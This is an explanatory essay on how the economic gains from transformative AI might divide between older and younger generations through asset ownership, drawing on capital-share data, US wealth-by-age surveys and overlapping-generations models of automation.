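# How the gains from transformative AI could divide between generations through asset ownership

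## Generations, assets and the share of income that goes to owners

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that can do most of today's paid work and that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most households now live on wages. If machines take over much of their work, a larger share of what the economy produces may go to whoever owns the machines, the companies that run them and the land they stand on. Older people own most of these assets because they have had longer to buy them. AI could therefore make a country far richer while most of the gain goes to people who were already old or rich when it arrived.

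Suppose investors learn that machines will soon do most work. A 65-year-old has a house and a pension fund, while a 25-year-old has neither. An asset is anything a person can own that yields income or a useful service over time, such as a company share, a flat or a field. Its price depends on the income investors expect from it and on the discount rate, the yearly return they require, which they use to convert future income into a price today. As an invented example, a pension fund whose holdings pay $20,000 a year indefinitely is worth $400,000 at a discount rate of 5 percent ($20,000 divided by 0.05). If investors come to expect double the profits, the fund's value rises to $800,000 that same day, and the 65-year-old gains $400,000 just by owning it. If the news also raises the discount rate to 8 percent, the fund is worth only $500,000.

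In the widest sense, the 25-year-old's wealth is future pay. Forty years of wages at $50,000, discounted at the same 5 percent, are worth about $860,000, over twice the original value of the pension fund. But the 25-year-old cannot sell shares in that future pay, and the news puts it in doubt. The 25-year-old could still end up better off, for instance by finding well-paid work that machines do badly or by inheriting from a 65-year-old.

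Nearly everyone is poorer at 25 than at 65 because people save over a working life. This age gap means that a difference in wealth between these two people does not by itself show that one generation has done badly. A cohort gap exists when a generation, or cohort (people born in the same span of years), is poorer at 25 than its parents were at 25. Transformative AI could turn an age gap into a cohort gap if it arrived after older people had bought their assets and before younger people had earned the money to buy any.

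Wealth also varies within a cohort, and plenty of 65-year-olds have no pension fund. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. A shift of income from workers to owners would not benefit these people, whatever their age, but it would benefit some 25-year-olds with rich parents.

### When more machines raise wages, and when they do not

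The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of assets, as profit, interest and rent. The rest, the labour share, pays for work. Whether the capital share rises as a country builds more machines depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labour changes when the ratio of wages to the rental price of capital changes by 1 percent.

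Suppose capital per worker rises by 1 percent. Because machines are more plentiful, the rent on each falls relative to the wage by 1/σ percent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is 0.5, the relative rent falls by 2 percent, which more than offsets the extra machines, so owners' total income shrinks relative to wages. If σ is 2, it falls by only half a percent, and owners gain relative to workers. Capital and labour are called gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

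For a fuller example, start with an economy that has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. Double the stock of machines, and hold the workforce and the technology fixed. The standard formula with a constant elasticity gives these results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Total income | Wages | Income of owners | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | 125 | 94 | 31 | 25% |
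| 1 | 132 | 79 | 53 | 40% |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | 136 | 70 | 66 | 49% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 140 | 60 | 80 | 57% |

In the top row, owners have twice as many machines but earn less from them in total, while wages rise by more than half. Other people's saving therefore raises the pay of a 25-year-old who owns nothing. In the bottom row, all the extra income goes to owners.

When σ is 2, wages still rise even though the labour share falls. People debating AI often confuse a falling labour share with falling wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a separate kind of capital alongside ordinary equipment. In that model, more AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but it lowers wages only once that elasticity exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers earn more than before, but owners'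 income grows faster.

### What past data can and cannot settle

Most of the evidence puts the past century in the top row. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. Their simple average is 0.9, close to the 1 that many models assume for convenience. But the noisier estimates tend to be larger, as one would expect if researchers and journals favour positive, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods, mainly those that compare industries instead of countries and use the price of capital as well as wages, lowers it to 0.3, with an upper confidence limit of 0.6.

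The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, however, estimated a value above 1, and Thomas Piketty's account of rising inequality in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* depends on one. Trammell agrees with the majority, partly because inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input.

These findings carry over to AI only in part. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that "capital" in these studies covers too many kinds of equipment to be informative about AI in particular. An elasticity estimated on warehouses, lorries and lathes describes what happened when firms bought more of them, not what happens when a machine can take over its operator's job.

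*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes output in the industrial economy as Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. In this economy, more capital makes each unit of labour more valuable. Once AI and robots can do any human job, the formula becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for the new machines, including compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI). Because M is added to L, an extra machine does what an extra worker does. Employers then have no reason to pay a worker more than the equivalent machine costs, and firms can keep building machines. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) summarises a model by Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role.

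This result requires full or nearly full automation. If a few important goods still require people, demand for their labour could rise sharply as everything else becomes cheap, and the labour share could even rise. The long-run argument therefore depends on whether human labour remains a bottleneck for any important good, which past elasticities cannot show.

A low elasticity does not protect the labour share in the meantime either. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by either a worker or capital. The tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of 0.5. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to the owners of capital, however small the saving that prompted the switch. The tasks left to people become a bottleneck and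 spending on them rises, which pushes the labour share up, but with enough automation the capital share still rises.

### The capital share now, and in 2030

Estimates of the current capital share depend heavily on the source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the labor share for US businesses outside farming. Press coverage such as Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) described the remaining 47.2 percent as profits, dividends, rents and interest, or "capital", which would put the capital share at about 47 percent.

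In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York use the national accounts to show that capital's share is less than half. Of each dollar of gross income in the second quarter of 2026, workers received 50.4 cents in pay and benefits. Profits after tax, interest and rent came to nearly 17 cents. Another 6.7 cents went to people who run their own businesses, whose pay and profit can't be cleanly separated. Most of the rest was nearly 17 cents of depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment, and almost 10 cents of taxes. Capital's share of the income that people actually receive is between 22.6 and 31.7 percent, depending on how self-employment income is classified.

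That net measure suits a question about generations because depreciation is not income that pensioners can live on. It also shows less dramatic changes over time. On this basis, the labour share was about 69 percent in the late 1940s, 75 percent in the 1970s and 68.3 percent in 2026. The share that clearly belongs to capital rose from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent, but the biggest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before the current AI tools existed.

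In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026) doubts that shareholders are pulling ahead. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent, while dividends and interest grew by 52 percent. Most of the growth in profits was in earnings that companies kept, which rose by 168 percent. This objection is weak for a 65-year-old with a pension fund, because retained profits still belong to shareholders, who can collect them later through higher share prices.

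Korinek and colleagues start from a conventional figure of 40 percent for the owners' share of income, which includes depreciation, and work out three scenarios for the start of 2030. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| US economy in 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks performed with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
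| Total labour income, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Capital share | 40.0% | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |

The scenarios differ in both the amount of AI and how disruptive it is. In the modest scenario, AI replaces people in half of its uses and helps them in the rest, and one new human task appears for every two that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, AI replaces people in 90 percent of its uses and no new tasks appear. The economy is then a third larger than it would have been, but workers as a group earn almost the same, so nearly all of the gain goes to owners. The median answers from 10,980 US adults surveyed in August 2026 are close to the substantial scenario.

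These shares look high compared with DiSalvo and York's because they include depreciation. Subtracting it, at the 5 percent a year that Korinek and colleagues assume, leaves owners with roughly 27 percent of net income without AI and 43 percent in the extreme scenario. Even that scenario is well short of full automation, since it includes no rapid progress in robotics and ends in 2030.

How much of the gains owners keep also depends on how fast investors can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. If investors could add any amount at an unchanged return, AI would raise the average wage in the substantial scenario by about 5.5 percent instead of about 2 percent. In standard models, investors eventually add enough capital to eliminate the extra return, and workers get the productivity gains. Until then,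 the people who hold capital earn the higher returns.

For the 25-year-old and the 65-year-old, then, a higher capital share is only the start. It could widen or narrow the distance between their generations through five channels:

- People buy assets out of their wages, so a cohort whose pay falls early in life may never save enough to live on the income of capital.
- Asset prices can jump as soon as investors expect higher profits, which enriches existing holders and may leave younger savers paying more for the same income.
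- Much of the value of AI may build up in private companies and in the compute they control, where ordinary savers have little chance to invest.
- Land differs from robots in that nobody can manufacture more of it, and Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects such irreproducible resources may become relatively more valuable.
- Inheritance and lifetime gifts eventually hand older people's gains to younger ones, though mainly to those whose parents had something to leave.

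## Who owns wealth at each age today

Most American capital belongs to people over 55, so they would be the first to gain from any increase in the income it earns. They held nearly $140 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, about three quarters of all household wealth, according to the Bank of America Institute. *The great Boomer hoard* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that share of wealth with their 31 percent share of the population. This somewhat overstates the imbalance because the population includes children, who own almost nothing. People over 55 head 47 percent of American families, so by that measure they own about one and a half times their proportionate share.

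### Where the figures come from

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, produces both of the main sources on wealth by age. For the Survey of Consumer Finances, interviewers ask several thousand families every three years what they own and what they owe. The difference is their net worth. The latest results are in the Fed's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), published in October. DQYDJ, a personal-finance site that analyses the raw data, counts 4,367 families in this survey, about a seventh of whom answered in early 2026.

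The survey defines a "family" as one financially dominant person or couple, plus everyone in the household who shares their finances. The family's age is that of the man in a mixed-sex couple and of the older partner in a same-sex couple. A 27-year-old who lives with and depends on a 60-year-old parent therefore counts as part of the parent's family, and the survey excludes student dormitories. Young people also set up their own households less often than they used to, a problem that Economist Writing Every Day's *Household Formation and Generational Wealth* raises for all comparisons of this kind. The young families in the survey are therefore less and less representative of their age group, and probably better off than it is as a whole.

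The Distributional Financial Accounts provide estimates for the years between surveys. They combine national balance sheets, which show how much US households own in total, with the survey, which shows how that wealth is divided among them, as the New York Fed's *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators* explains. The Fed updates the accounts every quarter, but until a new survey is available it has to project the old one forward, and the projection can be far off. When the Fed added the 2022 survey, its figure for millennials' wealth rose from $8.3 trillion to more than $13 trillion, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Young People Have a Lot More Wealth Than We Thought* (2024).

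The $140 trillion figure has the same weakness. Bank of America published it on 1 October 2026, eight days before the Fed released the new survey, so its split by age still rests on what families told interviewers in 2022. As a check, the right-hand column below is based on the new survey. Each figure in it is DQYDJ's average for an age group multiplied by the number of families in that group. The other wealth figures are from the accounts, as the website Wealth in America lists them for the third quarter of 2025.

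| Age of family head | Percent of families | Wealth in the accounts | Percent of wealth, accounts | Percent of wealth, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 29 | $11.4 trillion | 7 | 6 |
| 40–54 | 24 | $34.2 trillion | 20 | 21 |
| 55–69 | 26 | $72.0 trillion | 42 | 39 |
| 70 and over | 21 | $55.3 trillion | 32 | 33 |

In the survey, over-55s own 72 percent of the wealth, so "roughly three quarters" is about right. The survey also supports the claim that younger families own little, since families under 40 make up more than a quarter of all families but own about a fifteenth of the wealth.

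### Shares, retirement accounts and pension promises

Company shares matter most for the AI question, and older people own a larger fraction of them than of wealth in general. Households whose head was 70 or older held $19.7 trillion of shares and mutual funds (pooled investments in many companies) in mid-2025, almost twice as much as all households under 55, according to the data site Voronoi. Until 2014 the younger group held more. *We're living in the 'G-shaped economy'* (Ma, 2026) reports that baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, own about 54 percent of household shares and funds, worth close to $30 trillion. Millennials, born between 1981 and 1996, had about 8 percent in early 2025, or $3.9 trillion, according to Fortune.

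Many younger people own shares through workplace retirement plans without having chosen any themselves. In the usual American plan, the 401(k), part of each pay cheque goes into an account in the worker's name, which typically holds funds that buy shares. The Philadelphia Fed's *Why Some Americans Don't Invest in the Stock Market* counts this as indirect ownership, and with it included, 58 percent of families owned shares in 2022. The Investment Company Institute's *ICI Report Shows Mutual Funds Key Driver of Expanding Pool* found that 84 percent of fund-owning households under 50 hold funds through an employer's plan.

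Much of this comes down to paperwork. A 2006 law, the Pension Protection Act, encouraged employers to enrol staff automatically and let them opt out. More than 90 percent of workers take part under that arrangement, against about 60 percent where they have to sign up, according to figures from the fund manager Vanguard that Wolfe (2026), in *Morgan Stanley senior economist*, cites. Middle-aged workers are now as likely to have a retirement account as pensioners are, as the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments* shows:

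| Percent of adults who have | 18–24 | 25–54 | 55–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retirement account such as a 401(k) | 28 | 63 | 73 | 62 |
| A defined-benefit pension from an employer | 5 | 20 | 39 | 52 |
| Either of these | 29 | 66 | 79 | 78 |
| Shares, bonds or funds outside a retirement account | 18 | 33 | 45 | 48 |

These are percentages of people, so they don't measure how much each person owns. A 30-year-old worker with $8,000 in a 401(k) and a retired surgeon with $3 million each count once. Young people own stocks, but have little money in them so far.

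The defined-benefit pensions in the second row are employers' promises to pay a set income for life, usually based on salary and years of service. The survey leaves their value out of net worth, while the accounts include it. Empower's *Q2 2025 Wealth Watch Report*, which draws on the accounts, lists traditional pensions among household assets. Since 52 percent of people over 65 have such a pension and only 20 percent of those aged 25 to 54 do, the survey understates how much better off the old are.

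Omitting defined-benefit pensions matters less when judging who gains from AI. A retired teacher with such a pension receives much the same income whether share prices double or halve. If the pension fund's investments rise sharply, the gain goes mainly to the employer that guarantees the pension, because it can then contribute less. When the employer is public, that gain goes to taxpayers, many of whom are young.

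The survey's measure of net worth also excludes Social Security, the US state pension. Liu estimates in *Average Net Worth by Age in America (2026 Data)* that it is worth roughly $300,000 to $500,000 for a median earner at full retirement age, about as much as everything else a typical family owns at age 65. It too is a promise of income, with no claim on company profits.

Great Britain's official Wealth and Assets Survey includes the value of private defined-benefit pensions. Typical wealth in the survey peaks around retirement age and then falls, partly because a pension is worth less when fewer years of payments remain.

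### Where the rally of 2024 to 2026 went

The net worth of people over 55 rose by more than 20 percent in the two years to mid-2026, and AI played a large part. The "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large American technology companies, produced more than half of the 2025 gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and Goldman Sachs strategists attributed 85 percent of the index's return in the first months of 2026 to technology shares, as Lichtenberg reports. These figures are rough upper limits on AI's contribution to the index, because technology companies also earn money from other products.

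Household share portfolios grew by $10.3 trillion, or 18 percent, to $67.8 trillion in 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Given the holdings above, each further 10 percent rise in share prices would add about $3 trillion to boomers' wealth and $0.4 trillion to millennials'.

In the survey, the typical older family has not done as well out of this as one would expect. The medians below (half of families have more, half less) are the Fed's, as reported in *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed* (Beren, 2026), and the means are Liu's. The changes for the four middle groups are adjusted for inflation at the rate implied by the Fed's figures for all families.

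| Age of family head | Median, 2025 | Change in median since 2022, after inflation | Mean, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | $33,000 | −23% | $0.14 million |
| 35–44 | $155,600 | +5% | $0.67 million |
| 45–54 | $253,700 | −6% | $1.24 million |
| 55–64 | $411,900 | +3% | $1.87 million |
| 65–74 | $431,300 | −4% | $1.87 million |
| 75 and over | $504,900 | +37% | $1.95 million |

For ages 35 to 74, the typical family's wealth hardly changed. This is partly because the survey closed before most of the 2026 gains, but mainly because the typical family owns few shares. Axios notes that the richest tenth of households own about 87 percent of shares. Median family wealth within the richest tenth rose by 31 percent, to $3.6 million, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026).

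The jump among the over-75s is the exception, and the Fed attributes it mainly to the rising value of retirement accounts. In DQYDJ's finer age bands, the median is $442,000 for families aged 75 to 79, who are boomers, and $566,000 for those over 80, who belong to the previous generation. These figures do not support the idea that the first boomers also contributed to the jump by bringing their wealth into the group, but with about 250 families in each band, neither median is very reliable.

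Privately owned businesses had no comparable boom. In the second quarter of 2025, their value was flat while household shares and funds gained almost 10 percent, according to Empower. The Fed names a fall in business equity, the value of owners' stakes in their companies, as the main factor in the decline in wealth among families under 35. EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026) reports that these younger families' mean wealth fell by a third and their median by 23 percent. Most young families own no business, so the fall in business equity explains the drop in the mean better than the drop in the median.

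### Did young families fall behind?

News outlets reported the 23 percent fall. International Business Times' *Young Families Lost Wealth While Older Americans Got Richer* (2026), a representative article, adds that the typical family in the oldest group now has more than 15 times the wealth of the typical family in the youngest.

Jerome Famularo of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied within the week in *Are Boomers Getting Rich at Young Americans' Expense?* (2026). He concedes that the median wealth of young families fell in the survey, from $42,700 to $33,000, but argues that the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no change. This is a fair point, because the Fed interviewed only about 630 families under 35, and a different 630 would have given a different median. Median wealth also rises steeply within the group, from $13,000 at ages 18 to 24 to $64,000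 at 30 to 34, so a modest change in who answers can shift the group's median by thousands of dollars.

The choice of starting year matters as much as the sampling error. In 2019 the same median was roughly $18,000 in today's money. It more than doubled by 2022, after pandemic-era gains in share and house prices, and then lost part of that gain. Overall, the typical young family's wealth grew by about 80 percent between 2019 and 2025. But even on Famularo's most favourable reading, it did not grow between 2022 and 2025, when share prices soared.

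In December 2026, Sarah Wolfe, an economist at the bank Morgan Stanley, compared the wealth of generations at the same age, which separates differences between generations from differences due to age. After inflation, millennials had an average of $75,716 each in 2025, while members of Generation X (born between 1965 and 1980) had $32,009 each in 2009. Shares and funds account for $15,840 of the difference and property for $13,632, together about two thirds of it.

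Using 2009 as the comparison year for Generation X makes millennials look better off. The financial crisis had just cut the value of Generation X's homes and shares, while millennials were measured during a boom. Wolfe says that timing explains much of the lead, and that the figures are averages, calculated by dividing total wealth by the number of people. An average can rise a lot while the median person gains nothing. The survey's headline figure is a median for families under 35, many of them too young to be millennials, so the two results do not contradict each other. Older millennials are doing better than younger ones, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The millennial generation has split, new Fed research shows*, puts the dividing line at about age 35, below which only 22 percent of adults own their home.

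Median wealth at the same age has also varied widely. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used earlier generations' experience to estimate how much wealth a household should have at each age. The typical household born in the 1980s was 34 percent below that benchmark in 2016, and in 2018 the researchers asked whether people born in that decade would become a "lost generation". *Millennials Weren't a Lost Generation. They Were a Late One* (Croucher, 2026) reports that by 2022 the typical household in this group was 37 percent above the benchmark. Millennials look worse in a direct comparison with boomers. In research reported by Fortune (2024), the average millennial had 30 percent less wealth at 35 than boomers had at that age, although the richest tenth of millennials had 20 percent more than the richest boomers.

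In dollars, Americans born in the 1980s have probably caught up with what their parents had at the same age, but they have lost ground relative to the old. *Shifting Wealth of US Age Groups*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), summarises the economist Edward Wolff's comparison of each age group's wealth with the national average. Families over 75 had 1.05 times the average in 1983 and 1.5 times in 2022. Families under 35 fell from 0.27 times the average in 1989 to about 0.07 around 2018, then recovered to 0.15. Liu's means for 2025 put the two ratios at about 1.6 and 0.11, so the gap has started to widen again.

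Wolff attributes the long shift to home ownership, shareholdings and mortgage debt, according to the abstract quoted in Exploring the Problem Space's *Wealth and Age Part III*. The value of shares rose for both young and old families, but far more for the old.

### Rich and poor of the same age

Averages by age make the old sound uniformly comfortable. DQYDJ's breakdown shows how far from true that is.

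| Age of family head | A quarter have less than | Median | A tenth have more than | Median, leaving out the home | A quarter have less than, leaving out the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–39 | $11,000 | $125,000 | $1.1 million | $39,000 | $4,000 |
| 55–59 | $36,000 | $265,000 | $3.2 million | $127,000 | $7,000 |
| 65–69 | $112,000 | $437,000 | $3.5 million | $169,000 | $25,000 |
| 75–79 | $137,000 | $442,000 | $4.2 million | $152,000 | $15,000 |

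The typical family in its late twenties has $35,000 in wealth, and a quarter of families in their late fifties have no more than that. One in ten families in their late thirties has over $1.1 million, more than twice the median at any age from 65 to 79.

The last two columns are the most relevant to a boom in share prices. A quarter of families aged 75 to 79 have less than $15,000 apart from their home, including any car, savings and shares. Nearly a third of Americans over 55 have no retirement savings, as Lichtenberg reports, and more than half of those over 65 hold no shares, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. If AI doubled the value of every listed company, many of these people would gain little.

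The wealthiest tenth of boomer households held 71 percent of their generation's wealth in 2022. Boomers own 54 percent of all household stock. If that stock is divided among them in the same way as their wealth, the other nine tenths of boomers own about 16 percent of all household stock (29 percent of 54 percent). The true figure is probably lower, because stock ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general.

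## How cheaper machines can enrich the old and impoverish the young

Young families own so little that they will have to fund most of their old age by saving from their wages, which machines could cut. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) presents a small model of this danger. In its example of what economists call immiserising progress, machines become ten times as efficient, and only people who are already old gain. Every later generation ends up poorer than if the machines had never improved.

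Sachs and Kotlikoff had in mind machines like automatic toll booths, supermarket checkouts and driverless taxis. They point out that in 1950 the median income of American men aged 45 to 54 was 4 percent above that of men aged 25 to 34, and that by 2011 the gap was 41 percent. Women's incomes fit less well, since most of the change came before 1970 and the ratio then slipped. They also accept that competition from low-wage countries explains some of the trend, so these figures are a reason to study the model but do not test it.

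### When a better machine cuts pay

In this overlapping-generations model, a young generation and an old one are alive at the same time. Each period is half an adult life, or roughly 30 years. The young have only unskilled labour to sell. They earn a wage W, spend part of it and invest the rest in machines (M) and skills (S), both of which last for one period. The old live on the income from their machines and skills, and leave nothing to their children. Because experience counts as a skill, "the old" include senior professionals as well as pensioners.

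Production has two stages. Machines and unskilled labour (L) together do routine work (N), which then combines with skills to make the final output:

Q = Q[N(uM, L), S]

Here u is the efficiency of machines, so doubling u lets each machine do twice as much. If u rises by 1 percent while the amounts of machines, labour and skills stay the same, the amount of routine work grows by m percent, where m is machines' share of the income from routine work.

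This affects the young worker in two ways. Each hour of labour now has more machine power beside it, which raises its contribution to routine work by m/ε_ML percent, where ε_ML is the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled labour. But routine work has also become more plentiful relative to the skills it must be combined with, so each unit of it is worth less. That loss is mθ/ε_SN percent, where θ is the share of total income that skills earn and ε_SN is the elasticity of substitution between routine work and skills. Putting the two together:

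Percentage change in W = m × (1/ε_ML − θ/ε_SN)

The wage therefore falls when ε_ML is greater than ε_SN/θ. (Sachs and Kotlikoff's printed formula omits the factor m/ε_SN, which does not affect the condition because it is always positive.) If ε_SN is 1 and skills earn a third of all income, better machines cut the wage only when ε_ML exceeds 3.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, derive the same rule with ordinary capital in place of skills. In their model, "artificial labour" (AI and robots that do human work) reduces people's total labour income when its elasticity of substitution with human labour exceeds 1 divided by capital's share of income. The threshold is again 3 if capital earns a third of income. Past estimates of the elasticity for capital as a whole are far below this, but the elasticity for a machine that can take over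 a whole job might exceed it.

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, the skilled always gain, because better machines make routine work cheaper and skills relatively scarce. This part of the model fits AI least well, because a system that writes software or drafts contracts competes with skilled workers. An older professional whose expertise loses value would gain only as an owner of machines.

### Following one jump through the generations

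In the paper's numerical example, Q = 10·√(N·S) and N = L + uM, with L equal to 1. Because workers (L) and machines (M) are added together in N, they are perfect substitutes, and a rise in u is certain to cut the wage. The young save half of what they earn.

An extra unit of routine work adds 5·√(S/N) to output, and an extra unit of skill adds 5·√(N/S). Savers invest wherever the return is higher, until machines and skills have the same return. When u is 1, this happens when S equals N, so the wage is 5.00. Each young person spends 2.50 and invests the other 2.50 in 0.75 machines and 1.75 units of skill. Each unit returns 5.00, so the old have 12.5 to spend.

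If u unexpectedly jumps to 10, the existing machines do the work of 7.5 people instead of 0.75, and N rises from 1.75 to 8.5. Skills stay at 1.75, so the wage drops to 5·√(1.75/8.5), or 2.27. The old receive 36.3, nearly three times what they expected, and slightly more than half comes from their skills.

The young of that period can invest only 1.13. They also put a smaller share of it into skills, because machines earn a higher return until skills become scarce enough to earn the same. As a result, the next generation's wage falls to 1.58 and stays there.

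| | Before the jump | Period of the jump | One period later | Two periods later and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Skills | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Total output | 17.5 | 38.6 | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| Wage of the young | 5.00 | 2.27 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Consumption of the old | 12.5 | 36.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |

Whole lives can be compared by the steady level of consumption that would be as good as what each generation actually gets in youth and old age. Before the jump, this level is 5.59. It rises 70 percent, to 9.53, for people who are old at the jump. It falls to 4.51 for those who are young at the jump, and to 3.14 for everyone born later, which is 44 percent less than before. Output more than doubles at the jump, so a government could in principle tax part of the old generation's unexpected gain and leave every generation better off.

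These figures follow from Sachs and Kotlikoff's stated parameters, but they differ from those in their table. In the table, the wage falls from 5.10 to 2.53 and then to 2.03, and output settles above its original level instead of a fifth below it. Those numbers match a production function with an exponent of 0.6 on N, not the stated 0.5. With 0.6, later generations lose 20 percent instead of 44, and people who are young at the jump lose only about 1 percent. The paper's conclusion holds with either exponent, but a modest further increase would reverse it. The long-run loss disappears at two thirds, and later generations gain above that.

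Sachs and Kotlikoff describe a spiral in which low wages reduce saving, and low saving leaves the next generation with fewer machines and skills and so even lower wages. In their example, however, low saving does not reduce wages further. The wage depends only on the ratio of skills to routine work, and investors choose the same ratio however much they have to invest. Even if people see the jump coming and so invest the full 2.50 the period before, the wage still drops straight to 1.58. Low saving does leave people with little to live on in old age. Each unit saved eventually earns 15.8 instead of 5.00, but the young can save so little that their old-age income is no higher than before the jump. The full spiral would require machines and workers to be imperfect substitutes.

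### Small advances can hurt while large ones help

The argument applies to anything that makes labour productive and that savers can stop buying, not just to skills. In *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), it applies to ordinary machinery. Traditional firms combine machines with workers, while robots make the same product without workers. When robots improve, investors move money out of traditional machines until the remaining ones earn as much as robots do. Workers then have less equipment and produce less, so their wage falls even though their employer uses no robots.

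Suppose traditional machines earn a third of the income in the firms that use them. Doubling the productivity of robots then cuts the wage by 29 percent and doubles the return on savings. Whether later generations lose overall depends on how much of their pay they save, since only savings benefit from the higher return. If ε is the machines' share of income in traditional firms, people born later lose when

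saving rate < ε/(1 − ε)

When ε is one third, later generations lose if the saving rate is below 50 percent. At 30 percent, the doubling leaves every later generation 13 percent worse off over its lifetime. The generation that earns the old wage but retires on the new return is 23 percent better off. The same rule applies to Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, with the skills' share in place of ε. That share is one half, so later generations would lose at any saving rate below 100 percent.

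Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda explain in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (2018) why saving more would not restore wages. The productivity of robots sets the return on capital, which sets how much machinery traditional firms use and therefore how much a worker can produce. Any additional saving goes into robots, so young people who save more are richer in old age but do not raise their children's wages.

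The 2015 paper then adds a second product that robots cannot make, such as personal services that depend on human contact. People always spend the same fraction of their budget on it. As long as robots and workers both make the first product, the earlier result largely holds. In the first simulation, where people spend half their budget on the second product, raising robot productivity from 1.25 to 2 brings a short boom and then lower welfare for everyone born afterwards. The harm is smaller if human services need little equipment. With the one-third share used above and no equipment in services, later generations gain if they save more than 25 percent of their pay.

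The outcome can change completely when robots become productive enough to make all of the first product, leaving every worker to provide human services. As robot-made goods become more abundant, people spend more on those services and bid up their price, because the number of workers is fixed. Wages rise with the price, the young save more, and their savings pay for more robots. With the first simulation's parameters, this cycle produces permanent growth once robots' productivity passes about 7.6, six times the initial level.

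A second simulation models four successive improvements. The first two lower the welfare of later generations. The third starts a cycle in which some generations are lucky enough to work while wages are high and retire while returns are high. The fourth starts endless growth. Sachs and colleagues call this path a "noisy U".

If this is right, a 25-year-old would be worse off with AI that does half of all work than with AI that does nearly all of it. But this holds only if people keep spending a constant share of their income on things only humans can provide. Sachs and colleagues have no strong view on whether they would, and note that a shift in spending towards robot-made goods would make the losses worse. If AI could provide the human services too, spending on them would no longer protect the young.

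### A boom before the bust

In these models, the wage of the young drops as soon as the machines improve. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, study a technology that raises that wage at first. Their model economy produces goods with physical capital and software, and services with human labour alone. Some workers can either write software or provide services. Software initially becomes useless within one period, which they take to be 30 to 40 years, until a breakthrough allows 70 percent of it to survive into the next.

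New software becomes more valuable because its owner can use it or rent it out for longer, so programmers' pay rises and more people take up programming. But the stock of old software grows every period, and eventually programmers are needed only to replace what wears out. By then they are also competing with software written by people who have since died. Capital also shrinks, partly because pay has fallen and partly because the young now spend some of their savings on old software instead of new equipment.

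How bad the bust is depends on how much the young save:

| Change from before the breakthrough | Young save 20% of their income | Young save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income, at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income, long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wage, at its peak | +7.6% | +20.5% |
| Wage, long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Physical capital, long run | about −65% | −35.8% |

The winners here differ from those in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model. At the lower saving rate, people who are young at the breakthrough gain 14.2 percent over their lifetimes, while those born in the long run lose 16.5 percent. Those already old are barely affected, because software did not last before the breakthrough and so they have no stock of it that could jump in value. Today's older Americans own many shares in technology companies, so Sachs and Kotlikoff's model is closer to their situation on this point.

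Other assumptions change the results again. If programmers and other workers need each other to produce services, and the young save 70 percent, programmers' pay ends up 18.1 percent lower and other workers' pay 10.8 percent higher. If people also shift their spending towards machine-made goods at the time of the breakthrough, long-run national income falls by 30.3 percent instead of rising.

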